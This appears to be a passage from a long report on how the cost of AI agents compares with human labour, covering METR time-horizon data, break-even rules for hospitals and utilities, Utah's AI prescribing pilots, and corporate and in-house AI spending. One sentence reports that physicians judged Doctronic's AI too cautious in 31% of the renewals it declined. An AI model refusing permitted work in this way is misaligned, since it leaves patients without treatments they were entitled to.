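Every such line has a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs lie further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the line for the lowest hourly cost that the model's curve touched, and called the point of contact the sweet spot. Doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon up to that point, after which the gains shrink. He also marked a saturation point, where the curve's slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so that 10% more spending adds 1% to the horizon.

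| | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| Human software engineer, at best | $120 |
| Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cheapest point | $0.40 |
| o3, cheapest point | $40 |
| Grok 4, start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3, full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

By these figures, GPT-5 needed about $10 per task to reach a 45-minute horizon and $240 to reach two hours, so a horizon less than three times as long cost nearly 25 times as much. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. If that pattern continued, few customers would pay for tasks at each new horizon when models first reached it, and practical use would fall increasingly far behind METR's trend. Ord's argument that high costs give society time depends on such a gap.

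Ord called the evidence moderate. The chart shows only a few models, and the plateau is hard to find on some curves because they jump at the end, where the model gave its answer only at the last moment. A bigger problem is that METR had apparently estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an expensive older model. Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. A later METR chart, measured in tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. If the true costs were a fifth of the estimates, o3 would cost $70 an hour at its full horizon and GPT-5 would cost $24 an hour on two-hour tasks, both well below the engineer's $120.

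### The reanalysis of METR's runs

The LessWrong analyst used METR's records of individual runs to calculate each run's cost ratio, or AI cost divided by human pay. For each model, the analyst took the median ratio across successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's horizon. This median was roughly 3% for current frontier models, or $3.60 an hour compared with $120 an hour for Ord's engineer. The ratio did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

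The analyst also asked how much slower progress would have been if companies had refused to pay more than a set fraction of human cost. An agent's affordable horizon is the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost is under the cap, given success) ≥ 50%

Since 2024, horizons doubled about every three months without a cap on cost, and every 3.0 to 3.3 months with caps between 1/4 and 1/32 of human cost.

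A cap of 1/32, or 3.1%, is close to the typical cost ratio, so it excludes some models and shortens the horizons of others. But horizons can be shorter at each date and still grow at the same rate. If a cap halved every horizon, a company that kept to it would reach each task length one doubling time late, which is about three months, and the delay would not grow over time.

### Why the two methods disagree about GPT-5

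When GPT-5 succeeded on tasks that take people one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29. Yet by Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon of one to two hours.

The difference arises because the cost axis on METR's chart shows the most the agent may spend on any one task. Raising this cap above $10 doesn't affect a task that costs $1.29, but it lets GPT-5 finish some tasks that take people four to 16 hours. Those extra successes shift the whole fitted curve, including its 50% point, towards longer tasks. The calculation then divides the cost of a very long task by the length of a much shorter one.

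Suppose an agent does one-hour tasks for $1.50 each. With a spending cap of $2 per task, its horizon is one hour. Raising the cap to $15 lets it also complete some four-hour tasks, at the full $15 each, and its fitted horizon rises to 1.6 hours. Dividing $15 by 1.6 hours gives more than $9 an hour, but the agent never works at that rate, because the one-hour tasks still cost $1.50 an hour and the four-hour tasks cost $3.75 an hour.

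Across the models in the reanalysis, a simplified version of Ord's method gave rates of $5 to $59 an hour, 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful tasks near the horizon. An error that varies this much between models could create a trend or hide one, so the reanalysis is the better guide to what a task costs. Ord's curves are still useful for showing how quickly the benefit of a bigger budget shrinks.

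### Three weaknesses in the 3% figure

#### It counts only successes

Agents may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap. This selection probably explains why the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer in the reanalysis. Including failed runs raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which cost a lot to run even when they fail, but changed it little for most other models.

Someone who keeps retrying until the agent succeeds pays, on average,

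cost per success = s + f × (1 − p) ÷ p

where s is the cost of a successful attempt, f is the cost of a failed one and p is the chance of success. If p is 50% and both kinds of attempt cost 3% of human pay, each success costs 6%. If failures cost ten times as much, each success costs 33%. A failed attempt would have to cost 97% of human pay before the agent lost its price advantage.

However, GPT-5 never solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retrying those would waste money. A company might instead let the agent try each task once and give the failures to an engineer. If the agent succeeds half the time, and each success costs 3% and each failure 10% of what an engineer would cost, the total would be 56.5% of the cost of using engineers alone. Making the agent free would reduce this only to 50%. Almost all of the remaining expense is for tasks the agent can't do, so better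 models would save far more than cheaper ones.

For tasks much longer than a model's 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, whether an agent costs less than a person depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Agent economics: a BOTEC on feasibility*, a back-of-the-envelope calculation from February 2026, builds on Ord's earlier suggestion that agents have a half-life, meaning that their chance of success halves each time a task grows by a fixed length. The cost per success then rises exponentially with task length, while human cost rises only in proportion to it. METR's fitted curve falls more slowly. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. Their formula is symmetric, so the success rate at five times the 50% horizon should be about 20%.

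The table compares the two assumptions. It supposes that every attempt, successful or not, costs 3% of human pay and that retries are independent.

| Task length, as a multiple of the horizon | Success, half-life | Cost per success | Success, METR's curve | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% of human pay | 50% | 6% of human pay |
| 2 | 25% | 12% | 36% | 8% |
| 5 | 3% | 96% | 20% | 15% |
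| 10 | 0.1% | 31 times human pay | 12% | 25% |

Under the half-life assumption, agents stop being worth their price on tasks longer than about five times their horizon. Making them ten times cheaper would raise that limit only to about eight times the horizon, whereas doubling the horizon would double the limit. On METR's curve, price hardly matters at any of these task lengths. Neither curve has been well tested on tasks so much longer than the horizon.

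#### It estimates prices

METR's data give one total token count per run. The analyst multiplied this count by the simple average of the model's input and output prices on the OpenRouter marketplace. That average assumes half of the tokens are output, but the share is far smaller for agents that resend their transcripts. In the 100-turn coding session on Claude Fable 5.2, for example, the average price with caching was 93 cents per million tokens, while the average of Fable's two list prices is $24. If METR's counts include all the resent text, the method would overstate costs. The analyst checked the method against the few tasks for which METR had recorded the exact cost and found the results reasonably close.

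The analyst also used substitutes for some prices. OpenRouter listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's own price, and the analyst used o1's price for o1-preview. Errors of this size could distort a comparison between two models, but a cost ratio of 3% would have to be more than 30 times too low for agents to cost as much as people.

#### It uses benchmark tasks

The human side of the ratio is uncertain too. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), experts estimated the human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's current set. The people who were timed were contractors who had never seen the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real issues from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

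This matters more than the errors in price. If a company's own engineer would work 5 to 18 times as fast as the contractor, a cost ratio of 3% becomes 15% to 54%. Doubling it to allow for failed attempts gives 30% to 108%, so in the worst case the agent is no cheaper than an engineer who already knows the code.

The human times also come only from successful attempts, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction, because employers pay for unsuccessful work too. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, though some of these contractors may have given up on tasks that a permanent employee would have finished.

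METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each additional kind reduced agents' success rate by about eight percentage points, after adjusting for task length. The average task had 3.2 kinds, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Agents improved just as fast on the messier tasks, but none of those had more than eight. The 3% figure therefore applies best to self-contained software work and is weak evidence about law, medicine or management.

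### Longer tasks and higher spending

The cost of an AI task can rise sharply without changing relative to the cost of having a person do it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, distinguishes two reasons why models use more computation than they used to. Models take on longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and they may cost more relative to a person doing the same task. He uses the term "inference scaling" only for the second.

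Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $4, when an engineer would cost $120. Its successor does an eight-hour task for $32, when an engineer would cost $960. The agent's cost has risen eightfold but is still 3.3% of the engineer's, so cost doesn't prevent the next model from making the same gain in task length. If the successor had instead spent $32 on the one-hour task to get a better result, it would have cost 27% as much as the engineer. Another eightfold increase would bring the agent's cost to $256, more than twice the engineer's $120.

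Greenblatt expects a model's horizon to grow roughly in proportion to spending at first and then level off, with more capable models reaching a longer horizon before levelling off. He suspected that most progress in 2025 came from extending this range, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where heavy spending probably helped. The curves he used to illustrate the idea were invented, but the idea predicts the flat cost ratio in the LessWrong analysis. METR also quotes a 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improve mainly by doing more kinds of tasks and being more reliable, and less by becoming more efficient.

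Greenblatt suggests that on work with easily checked results, eight times as much inference might double the horizon, the length of task an agent can complete. Each doubling multiplies the ratio of AI cost to human cost by four, because the human cost only doubles. Starting from 3%, two doublings bring the ratio to 48% and a third brings it to 192%. If horizons double every three months anyway, spending up to the level of human wages would bring a capability forward by seven to eight months. At $10,000 an hour, the figure Ord used for an expensive early system, the gain would be about 17 months. On these rough assumptions, cheaper models will soon match what expensive ones can do, and high costs will delay wide use only if the cheaper models fail to arrive on schedule.

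### When more spending stops helping

An agent can become more expensive than a person on work that can always be improved further. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) measures the budget at which this happens. Its test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR calculated, from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, that people need about 16 hours for each further 1% gain, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

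METR then let six models work alone on the March 2026 record, with budgets of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up in repeated testing. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and was cheaper than people up to a budget of $2,300. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and was cheaper up to $3,300. People could have made those gains for about $2,500 and $3,750, so using the full $10,000 would cost four times as much as people with GPT-5.5 and 2.7 times as much with Opus 4.8.

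Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup was wasteful. Cheaper experiments would not have changed the result much, because the agents stopped producing good ideas and most of what they tried was small adjustments to settings. The estimate of what people cost is also uncertain. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's limit falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the limit rises to $14,400.

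The speedrun fits Ord's account of shrinking returns better than METR's ordinary tasks do. It also resembles the research AI companies do to improve their models, so people could for a time remain the cheaper choice for part of that work. METR compared only agents and people working separately, and a researcher with an agent might do better than either.

### Models from the second half of 2026

Both the reanalysis and the speedrun study predate the current frontier models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the speedrun study left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 doubled Opus 4.8's performance on one test, Frontier-Bench, at a lower cost per task. Time horizons are also getting harder to measure. The latest model METR lists is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, and METR warns that its tasks can't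 reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Calculating a cost ratio at a newer model's horizon would require longer tasks and paying people to do them.

*AgentTime* (October 2026), a study of whether agents can control how long they work, reports what its runs cost at list prices. For 666 runs, the cost was about $3,000 with OpenAI's Sol, $9,000 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $12,000 with OpenAI's Astra. That is about $4.50, $13.50 and $18 a run, or the cost of two to nine minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. The researchers set reasoning effort to maximum and told the agents how long to work, so these figures don't show the least a successful result could cost.

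On FrontierCode, which tests whether code changes are good enough to merge, Fable 5.2 costs $6.72 an attempt at the cheaper of two settings. That is less than the same engineer would cost on any job that would take the engineer more than about three and a half minutes. At the top setting, an attempt costs $44.70 and the break-even point is 22 minutes, or 45 minutes if half of the attempts fail. For the model to cost as little as 3% of what the engineer does, the job would have to take the engineer almost two hours if the model runs at the cheaper setting, and more than 12 hours if it runs at the top one.

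## What holds back use in high-stakes roles

On METR's software tasks, AI agents cost about 3% of what people would earn for the same work. A low price per task is a much weaker reason to use AI in a hospital or a power company, where an error can injure someone or cut off a city's electricity. The buyer also has to pay for checking the AI's work and for the errors that the checks miss, and either can cost far more than running the model.

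### A break-even rule

A buyer who counts all of these costs will use AI when

model cost + checking cost + eₐ × L < cost of a person + eₚ × L

Here eₐ and eₚ are the chances that the AI and the person make an error that nobody catches, and L is the loss from such an error. If someone also checks the person's work, the cost of checking belongs on the right-hand side.

In the following invented example, an undetected error costs $50,000. The person makes one in 0.5% of cases and the AI in 1%.

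| | Person | AI | AI at a tenth of the price | AI with half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | $200 | $6 | $0.60 | $6 |
| Checking | – | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Expected loss from undetected errors | $250 | $500 | $500 | $250 |
| Total | $450 | $566 | $560.60 | $316 |

The AI does the work for 3% of the person's price, but it costs $116 more overall once the cost of errors is included. Cutting the AI's price tenfold would save $5.40, which would still leave the person cheaper. Halving the AI's error rate would save $250 and make the AI cheaper than the person.

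With the original error rates, the AI is the better choice only if an error costs less than $26,800. Making the model free would raise that limit to just $28,000. If the AI made no more errors than the person, it would be cheaper however much an error cost, and keeping the person would not make anyone safer.

The value of review also depends on how much an error costs. If the AI gets 5% of cases wrong and the reviewer catches four fifths of those errors, the $60 review pays for itself whenever an error costs more than $1,500. When an error costs $50,000, the review prevents an average loss of $2,000 a case. A buyer whose errors cost only $100 would skip the review and pay $6 a case for the model, plus an average of $5 for errors. A tenfold cut in the model's price would lower that buyer's total by almost half.

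The rule treats a rare disaster as equal to many small losses if the average loss is the same, which few hospitals or regulators would accept. It also assumes people know the error rates, which they usually don't for a new use of AI.

### When the price of the model matters

Price can still keep a buyer with little money from using the AI. The expected loss in the example is an average over thousands of cases, and much of it may fall on patients or insurers, but the buyer must pay for the model and the reviewers every month. A small clinic may be unable to do so even if the AI would save money overall.

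Price also matters when the volume of work is so high that no person would do it. If a power company had a model read 2 million security alerts a day at one cent each, it would pay $7.3 million a year. At a tenth of the price, it would pay $730,000. Without the model, most alerts would go unread, so a lower price could improve safety.

A buyer can also pay for repeated runs to make the result more reliable. If each run is wrong 5% of the time, and the runs fail independently, the majority answer of three runs is wrong 0.7% of the time. If halving the error rate in the main example takes 100 extra runs, the AI's total cost rises to $916 at $6 a run, about twice the person's. At 60 cents a run, the total is $370.60, less than the person's.

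Running a model several times on the same task helps only if different runs make different mistakes. A model that misreads a certain kind of scan may misread it every time. More runs would then add to the bill and give the buyer false confidence.

### Barriers in hospitals and utilities

*Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 43 non-profit US health systems in late 2024 and asked them to rank six barriers to using AI. Immature tools ranked in the top two for 77% of them, financial concerns for 47% and uncertainty about regulation for 40%. Systems with revenue above $5 billion ranked the barriers much as the others did. But only one of the 43 had revenue below $1 billion, compared with about a quarter of all US health systems, so the survey provides little evidence about the hospitals with the least money.

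In the same survey, two thirds of the health systems had deployed software for the early detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some of this software has sold at modest prices for more than five years, but several studies have questioned its accuracy. Only 38% of the health systems working with such risk predictions reported a high degree of success.

By contrast, all 43 were at least developing or piloting software that drafts clinical notes from a conversation between doctor and patient, and 53% reported a high degree of success with documentation tools. It probably helped that the doctor was in the room and can quickly check and correct the draft.

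Other surveys differ on how much cost matters. The 50 healthcare leaders surveyed for Guidehouse's *2026 healthcare trends report* (2026) named limited budgets as often as cybersecurity and privacy, according to BriefGlance's *Healthcare's AI Paradox* (2026). Cost ranked lower among the clinicians in *Clinician Perceptions of AI in Care*. In *Healthcare professionals show high AI enthusiasm but limited knowledge*, 43% of respondents called cost a barrier for the health system in general, and 54% called it a barrier at their own institution.

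Utilities ranked cost even lower. Cisco surveyed more than 175 decision-makers in 19 countries for its *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), and budget constraints came last among the nine obstacles they could choose from.

| | Who answered | Leading barrier | Share naming cost or budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poon and colleagues | 43 US health systems | Immature tools, 77% | 47%, second of six |
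| Guidehouse | 50 healthcare leaders | Cybersecurity and privacy, 48% | 48%, level with cybersecurity |
| *Healthcare professionals show high AI enthusiasm* | Healthcare professionals, on their own institutions | Leaders' lack of knowledge, 63% | 54%, third of the four most common |
| *Clinician Perceptions of AI in Care* | 61 clinicians | Resistance to changing how they work, 75% | 41%, fourth |
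| Cisco | Over 175 utility decision-makers | Cybersecurity, 41% | 22%, last of nine |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows, because some respondents ranked barriers and others ticked all that applied. The high figures for cost overstate the importance of inference prices, because "cost" in these surveys also covers buying, maintaining and updating the systems. A hospital that can't afford to connect a tool to its patient records, for example, gains little from cheaper tokens.

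Cisco's figures probably understate the problem for small utilities, because every company in the survey had revenue above $100 million. Cisco also sells networking and security equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that security is the main obstacle. Despite the obstacles, 62% of the utilities reported broad or mature deployment of AI. However, the uses they listed, such as process automation and predicting when equipment will need maintenance, don't necessarily give AI control of the grid.

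In December 2025, the US agencies NSA and CISA and their partners warned that AI brings new safety and security risks to the systems that run physical equipment. TechInformed reports that they told operators of critical infrastructure to assess whether AI suits a given use at all. Cisco writes that expanding AI requires a shift from workflows with a person in the loop to decisions between machines. That shift would remove the cost of human checking, but also the protection it gives.

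### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah authorised the company Nolla Health to let an AI issue initial prescriptions for acne. Nolla says no other US state regulator had allowed this. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the app produces a treatment plan within about 15 minutes. The service costs from $4.99 a month. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne.

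Physicians' involvement shrinks in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's own account:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Two | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
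| Three | – | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation | – |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives a stricter schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews in the third. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Nolla therefore needs at least 12 weeks to reach the third stage, even if the model costs nothing to run. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

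The stages also determine most of the cost. Suppose a physician costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each prescription. Checking then costs $10 per prescription in stage one, $5 in stage two and about 50 cents in stage three, apart from the cases with complications. For comparison, processing 10,000 input tokens and generating 2,000 output tokens would cost 16 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's list prices. On these assumptions, permission to check less would save Nolla far more than any fall in the price of tokens.

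A small trial can't rule out rare harm. If none of n patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. These limits may be good enough for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm. For a drug that could kill, a regulator might want evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 patients with no serious events. Testing therefore takes longer as the stakes rise.

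Utah's earlier pilots moved slowly too. Doctronic charges patients $4 to have its AI renew an existing prescription, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. After seven months, the company was still in this review phase, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When the AI declined to renew, they thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

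Legion, the company running a separate pilot for psychiatric drugs, needs over 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short, and even the 97% it reached after second physicians reviewed the disputed renewals would be too low.

Institutions have also objected. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic. The board wanted the pilot suspended immediately and complained that it had heard of the programme only after the system was live. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), kept the pilot going and set up a working group with the board. Federal law could also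 be an obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

### Ordinary business use

Where errors cost little, the price of the model makes up more of the total cost, so we would expect buyers to respond to it. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) measured this response with data from the OpenRouter marketplace, where several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices. They compared hosts of the same model on the same day to remove differences in model quality, and adjusted for lasting differences between hosts. They estimated a price elasticity of demand of −1.11, which means that a host whose price is 1% lower serves about 1.1% more tokens.

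Some of those tokens come from customers who would otherwise have used a rival host, so total demand must respond less than this. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends many requests to cheap hosts. Demirer and colleagues conclude that, in the short run, total use probably grows by a smaller proportion than the price falls, so buyers would spend less overall. They expect a stronger response over several years, because firms need time to decide how to use AI.

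If price falls tenfold, an elasticity of −1 implies ten times as much use, and an elasticity of −0.5 implies about three times as much. Nobody has directly measured the response to such a large price cut. But even a threefold increase would be much larger than the response in the hypothetical high-stakes example, where the person keeps the job after the same cut.

Most buyers on OpenRouter also use models weaker than the best one available. In December 2025, the strongest model scored above 0.7 on the scale that Demirer and colleagues used, but 90% of tokens went through models scoring about 0.6 or less. They saw the same pattern on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Price doesn't fully explain buyers' choices, though. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores, but their share of tokens on OpenRouter fell from 45% in August to only 25% in December. Demirer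 and colleagues suggest that test scores may miss real differences in ability, or that buyers worry about privacy and support.

Companies began to ration their spending on AI in 2026, as Roytburg (2026) shows in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* with data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. The top 1% of spenders, which supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. They still spent about $7,200 per employee a month, roughly a third of the rate Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had urged that spring, when he wanted engineers paid $500,000 a year to use $250,000 worth of tokens.

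Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, said companies were setting cheaper models as the default for their staff. Partly because of this, and partly because developers cut their prices, the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents. Kharazian also said the mid-priced models had become very good, so many of the companies that switched may have given up little.

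Large companies were slower to economise. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) shows that, in the months to the end of May, big cloud customers were still moving more of their use to expensive models while developers on OpenRouter moved to cheap ones. The two accounts are consistent if most of the rationing began in the summer, though they also cover different customers.

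### When a high price makes use riskier

High prices can increase risk if they lead buyers in sensitive roles to choose a weaker model or check outputs less. In the invented example, a buyer who counted every cost would do neither. A model at a tenth of the price saves $5.40 a case, but one extra undetected error in about 9,300 cases would cancel out the saving.

But the company that pays for the model often doesn't bear the whole loss. Skipping the $60 review adds $2,000 to the expected loss per case, but the company still gains if it bears less than 3% of that increase and patients, insurers or the public bear the rest. A company that charges a flat monthly fee has this incentive in every case, because each review reduces its profit. Liability law and compulsory review, as in Utah, counter this incentive.

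Some indirect evidence of the problem comes from hospitals. HIT Consultant reports that hospitals with one or two facilities devote a median of 2.3% of their 2026 budgets to AI governance and safety, compared with 6.8% at the largest systems. Only 15% of the small hospitals were highly confident they were ready for an audit of their AI, compared with 34% of the large ones. Poon and colleagues warn that financial pressure on health systems could reduce funding for testing and monitoring AI and so endanger patients. Neither source shows that token prices caused the shortage, but a hospital short of money might cut testing and monitoring first, because the savings are immediate and the harm may go unnoticed.

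Legal users on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens in late 2025, about a ninth of what people paid for help with search engine rankings. They may have been using cheap models to sort documents that a person would read later, or relying on weak models for serious work. The second explanation is less likely because Demirer and colleagues found that legal users were quick to adopt new models.

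Lower prices would reduce the temptation to use a weak model but would not remove the incentive to skip human review, which in the example costs ten times as much as the AI. A company could also pass a staged trial with an expensive model and later switch to a cheaper one. The physicians' agreement rate would have come from a system that patients no longer use. Regulators would therefore need to require a new round of review whenever the model changed.

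## Who can afford the most capable use

Ord warns that high running costs could limit the best AI to a few people. In 2026 a few people did have much better AI than everyone else, but only partly because of price. A provider may have too few chips to serve more customers, or a developer may refuse to sell a model at all. Cheaper inference lets more customers afford a model and lets the same chips serve more of them, but it doesn't give access to anyone the developer refuses to serve.

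### How long a price premium lasts

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first of 74 models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, with a score of 65 against a median of 40. At its top setting, it costs $26.54 per task and takes 44 minutes, more than three times the median time.

Buyers who can accept the previous best score pay far less. Results on the same index show how soon they could get a given score more cheaply in 2026:

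| To match | Buyers could use | Share of the original cost per task | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 40% | None, since companies sold both in September |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | 15% | Two and a half months |
| A score that cost $1.22 in February | The cheapest model in August | 2% | Under six months |

GPT-6 Astra had already matched Fable 5.1's score on the index at 40% of the cost, so GPT-6.2 Sol brought the cost of that score down to about 6% of Fable 5.1's. The index averages many skills, so a buyer who needs one in particular may wait longer for a similar drop in cost.

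The price cuts of summer 2026 were largest for the weaker models. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI cut its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens but kept its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5. Sol had cost five times as much as Luna and now cost 25 times as much. In September OpenAI added a new top model, GPT-6 Astra, at $10. By late November the newest Sol cost $2, so customers could buy something like the old flagship for less than half its former price, but the best model cost twice as much as the old flagship had.

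Companies' bills followed the same pattern. The average price that businesses paid Anthropic per token jumped after Fable 5 came out, and OpenAI's jumped after it released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but Roytburg reports that both later fell. Ramp's economist thinks businesses will pay high prices only until something nearly as good costs less. In September, cheaper models were already nearly as good for many jobs. Martindale (2026) writes in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-priced models have 90% of the flagships' capability at a sixth of the cost. The missing 10% matters little for short tasks but could determine whether an agent finishes a long one.

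List prices also overstate what individuals pay. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison, a software developer, calculated that 30 days of coding with two $100 subscriptions would have cost $2,180 at list prices, about 11 times the subscription price. Large companies paid the full rate for the same tokens. Ord remembers when $20 a month bought the best system available. That equality has partly survived at a higher price, since a subscriber with $200 a month can use models close to the best on sale, within the plan's limits.

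### Who pays for frontier models

Spending is much more concentrated than access. According to Ramp's data, the 1% of companies that spend most on AI supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. On average, each of them pays about 400 times as much as a company in the other 99%. Some of that gap is due to size, since a company with 50,000 employees needs more subscriptions than one with 50.

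Roytburg reports that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, saw a similar split in June, with a few technology-heavy companies able to afford frontier AI while the rest of the economy runs on "everyday" AI. But a company may also spend little because it has little use for the best model. Software companies may have more use for it because they employ many programmers, whose work is easy to hand to agents and to check.

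OpenAI's staff use the company's models without paying list prices, so their usage offers a rough test of how price affects adoption. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues compared how people inside and outside OpenAI use Codex, the company's tool for running agents. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used it, while outside adoption was lower and more uneven. Use also rose steeply in jobs with little connection to programming. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

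Lawyers elsewhere could presumably find similar uses, so the nature of the work doesn't fully explain why other companies use these tools so little. Price may be one reason, but habit, confidentiality rules and a lack of colleagues who know the tools may also contribute. Johnston and colleagues, who include OpenAI employees and paid contractors, did not separate these causes.

Even some of the richest companies in the world began to economise. Amazon and Meta dropped the internal leaderboards that ranked employees by the tokens they used, and Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These companies could easily have paid for more, so they must have doubted that the extra use was worth its price.

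### Computing capacity inside a developer

AI developers use their own models far more heavily than their customers do. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is $600,000 over 250 working days, or $876,000 if the agents run at the same rate every day of the year. The lower figure is about twice what an engineer would earn in a year at the hourly wage METR uses, and about seven times what Ramp's heaviest spenders pay per employee ($7,200 a month, or $86,400 a year).

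This is compatible with agents costing about 3% of human pay per task, because each researcher has agents do many tasks. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, $2,400 a day would buy about 300 of the 100-turn coding sessions. On average, each researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day.

Use is uneven even inside the company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that in mid-August the median researcher's use cost just over $600 a day, while each of the top tenth of users exceeded $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. At that rate, one person's use would cost $5.75 million over 250 working days.

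The median thus quadrupled in about two months, which fits the title of Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The amount of work probably grew more slowly than the dollar figure. The agents' running time per researcher less than doubled over the same period, from 3.1 workdays to 5.7. GPT-6 Astra also came out during that period at twice the list price of GPT-5.6 Sol, so switching to it would have raised the bill even for the same number of tokens.

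OpenAI pays only the cost of running its own models, not the list price. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion from August to December 2025 and spent $4 billion on computing for inference. If the same ratio held for researchers' use, $600,000 at list prices would cost the company about $400,000. The true figure is probably lower, because the $4 billion also covers free ChatGPT use and the $6 billion includes subscriptions that sell tokens well below list price.

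But when chips are scarce, using them for research means giving up something else, such as sales to customers. OpenAI says computing limits its research. In August it restricted experiments with Astra-class models for security reasons, and the chips assigned to them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models within the same week.

An outside buyer is therefore at a disadvantage, because it pays the margin and, in a shortage, gets only the capacity the developer chooses to sell. OpenAI's researchers seem to value that capacity highly. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents.

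### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI put an unusual amount of capacity into a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. OpenAI's agents proved that a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

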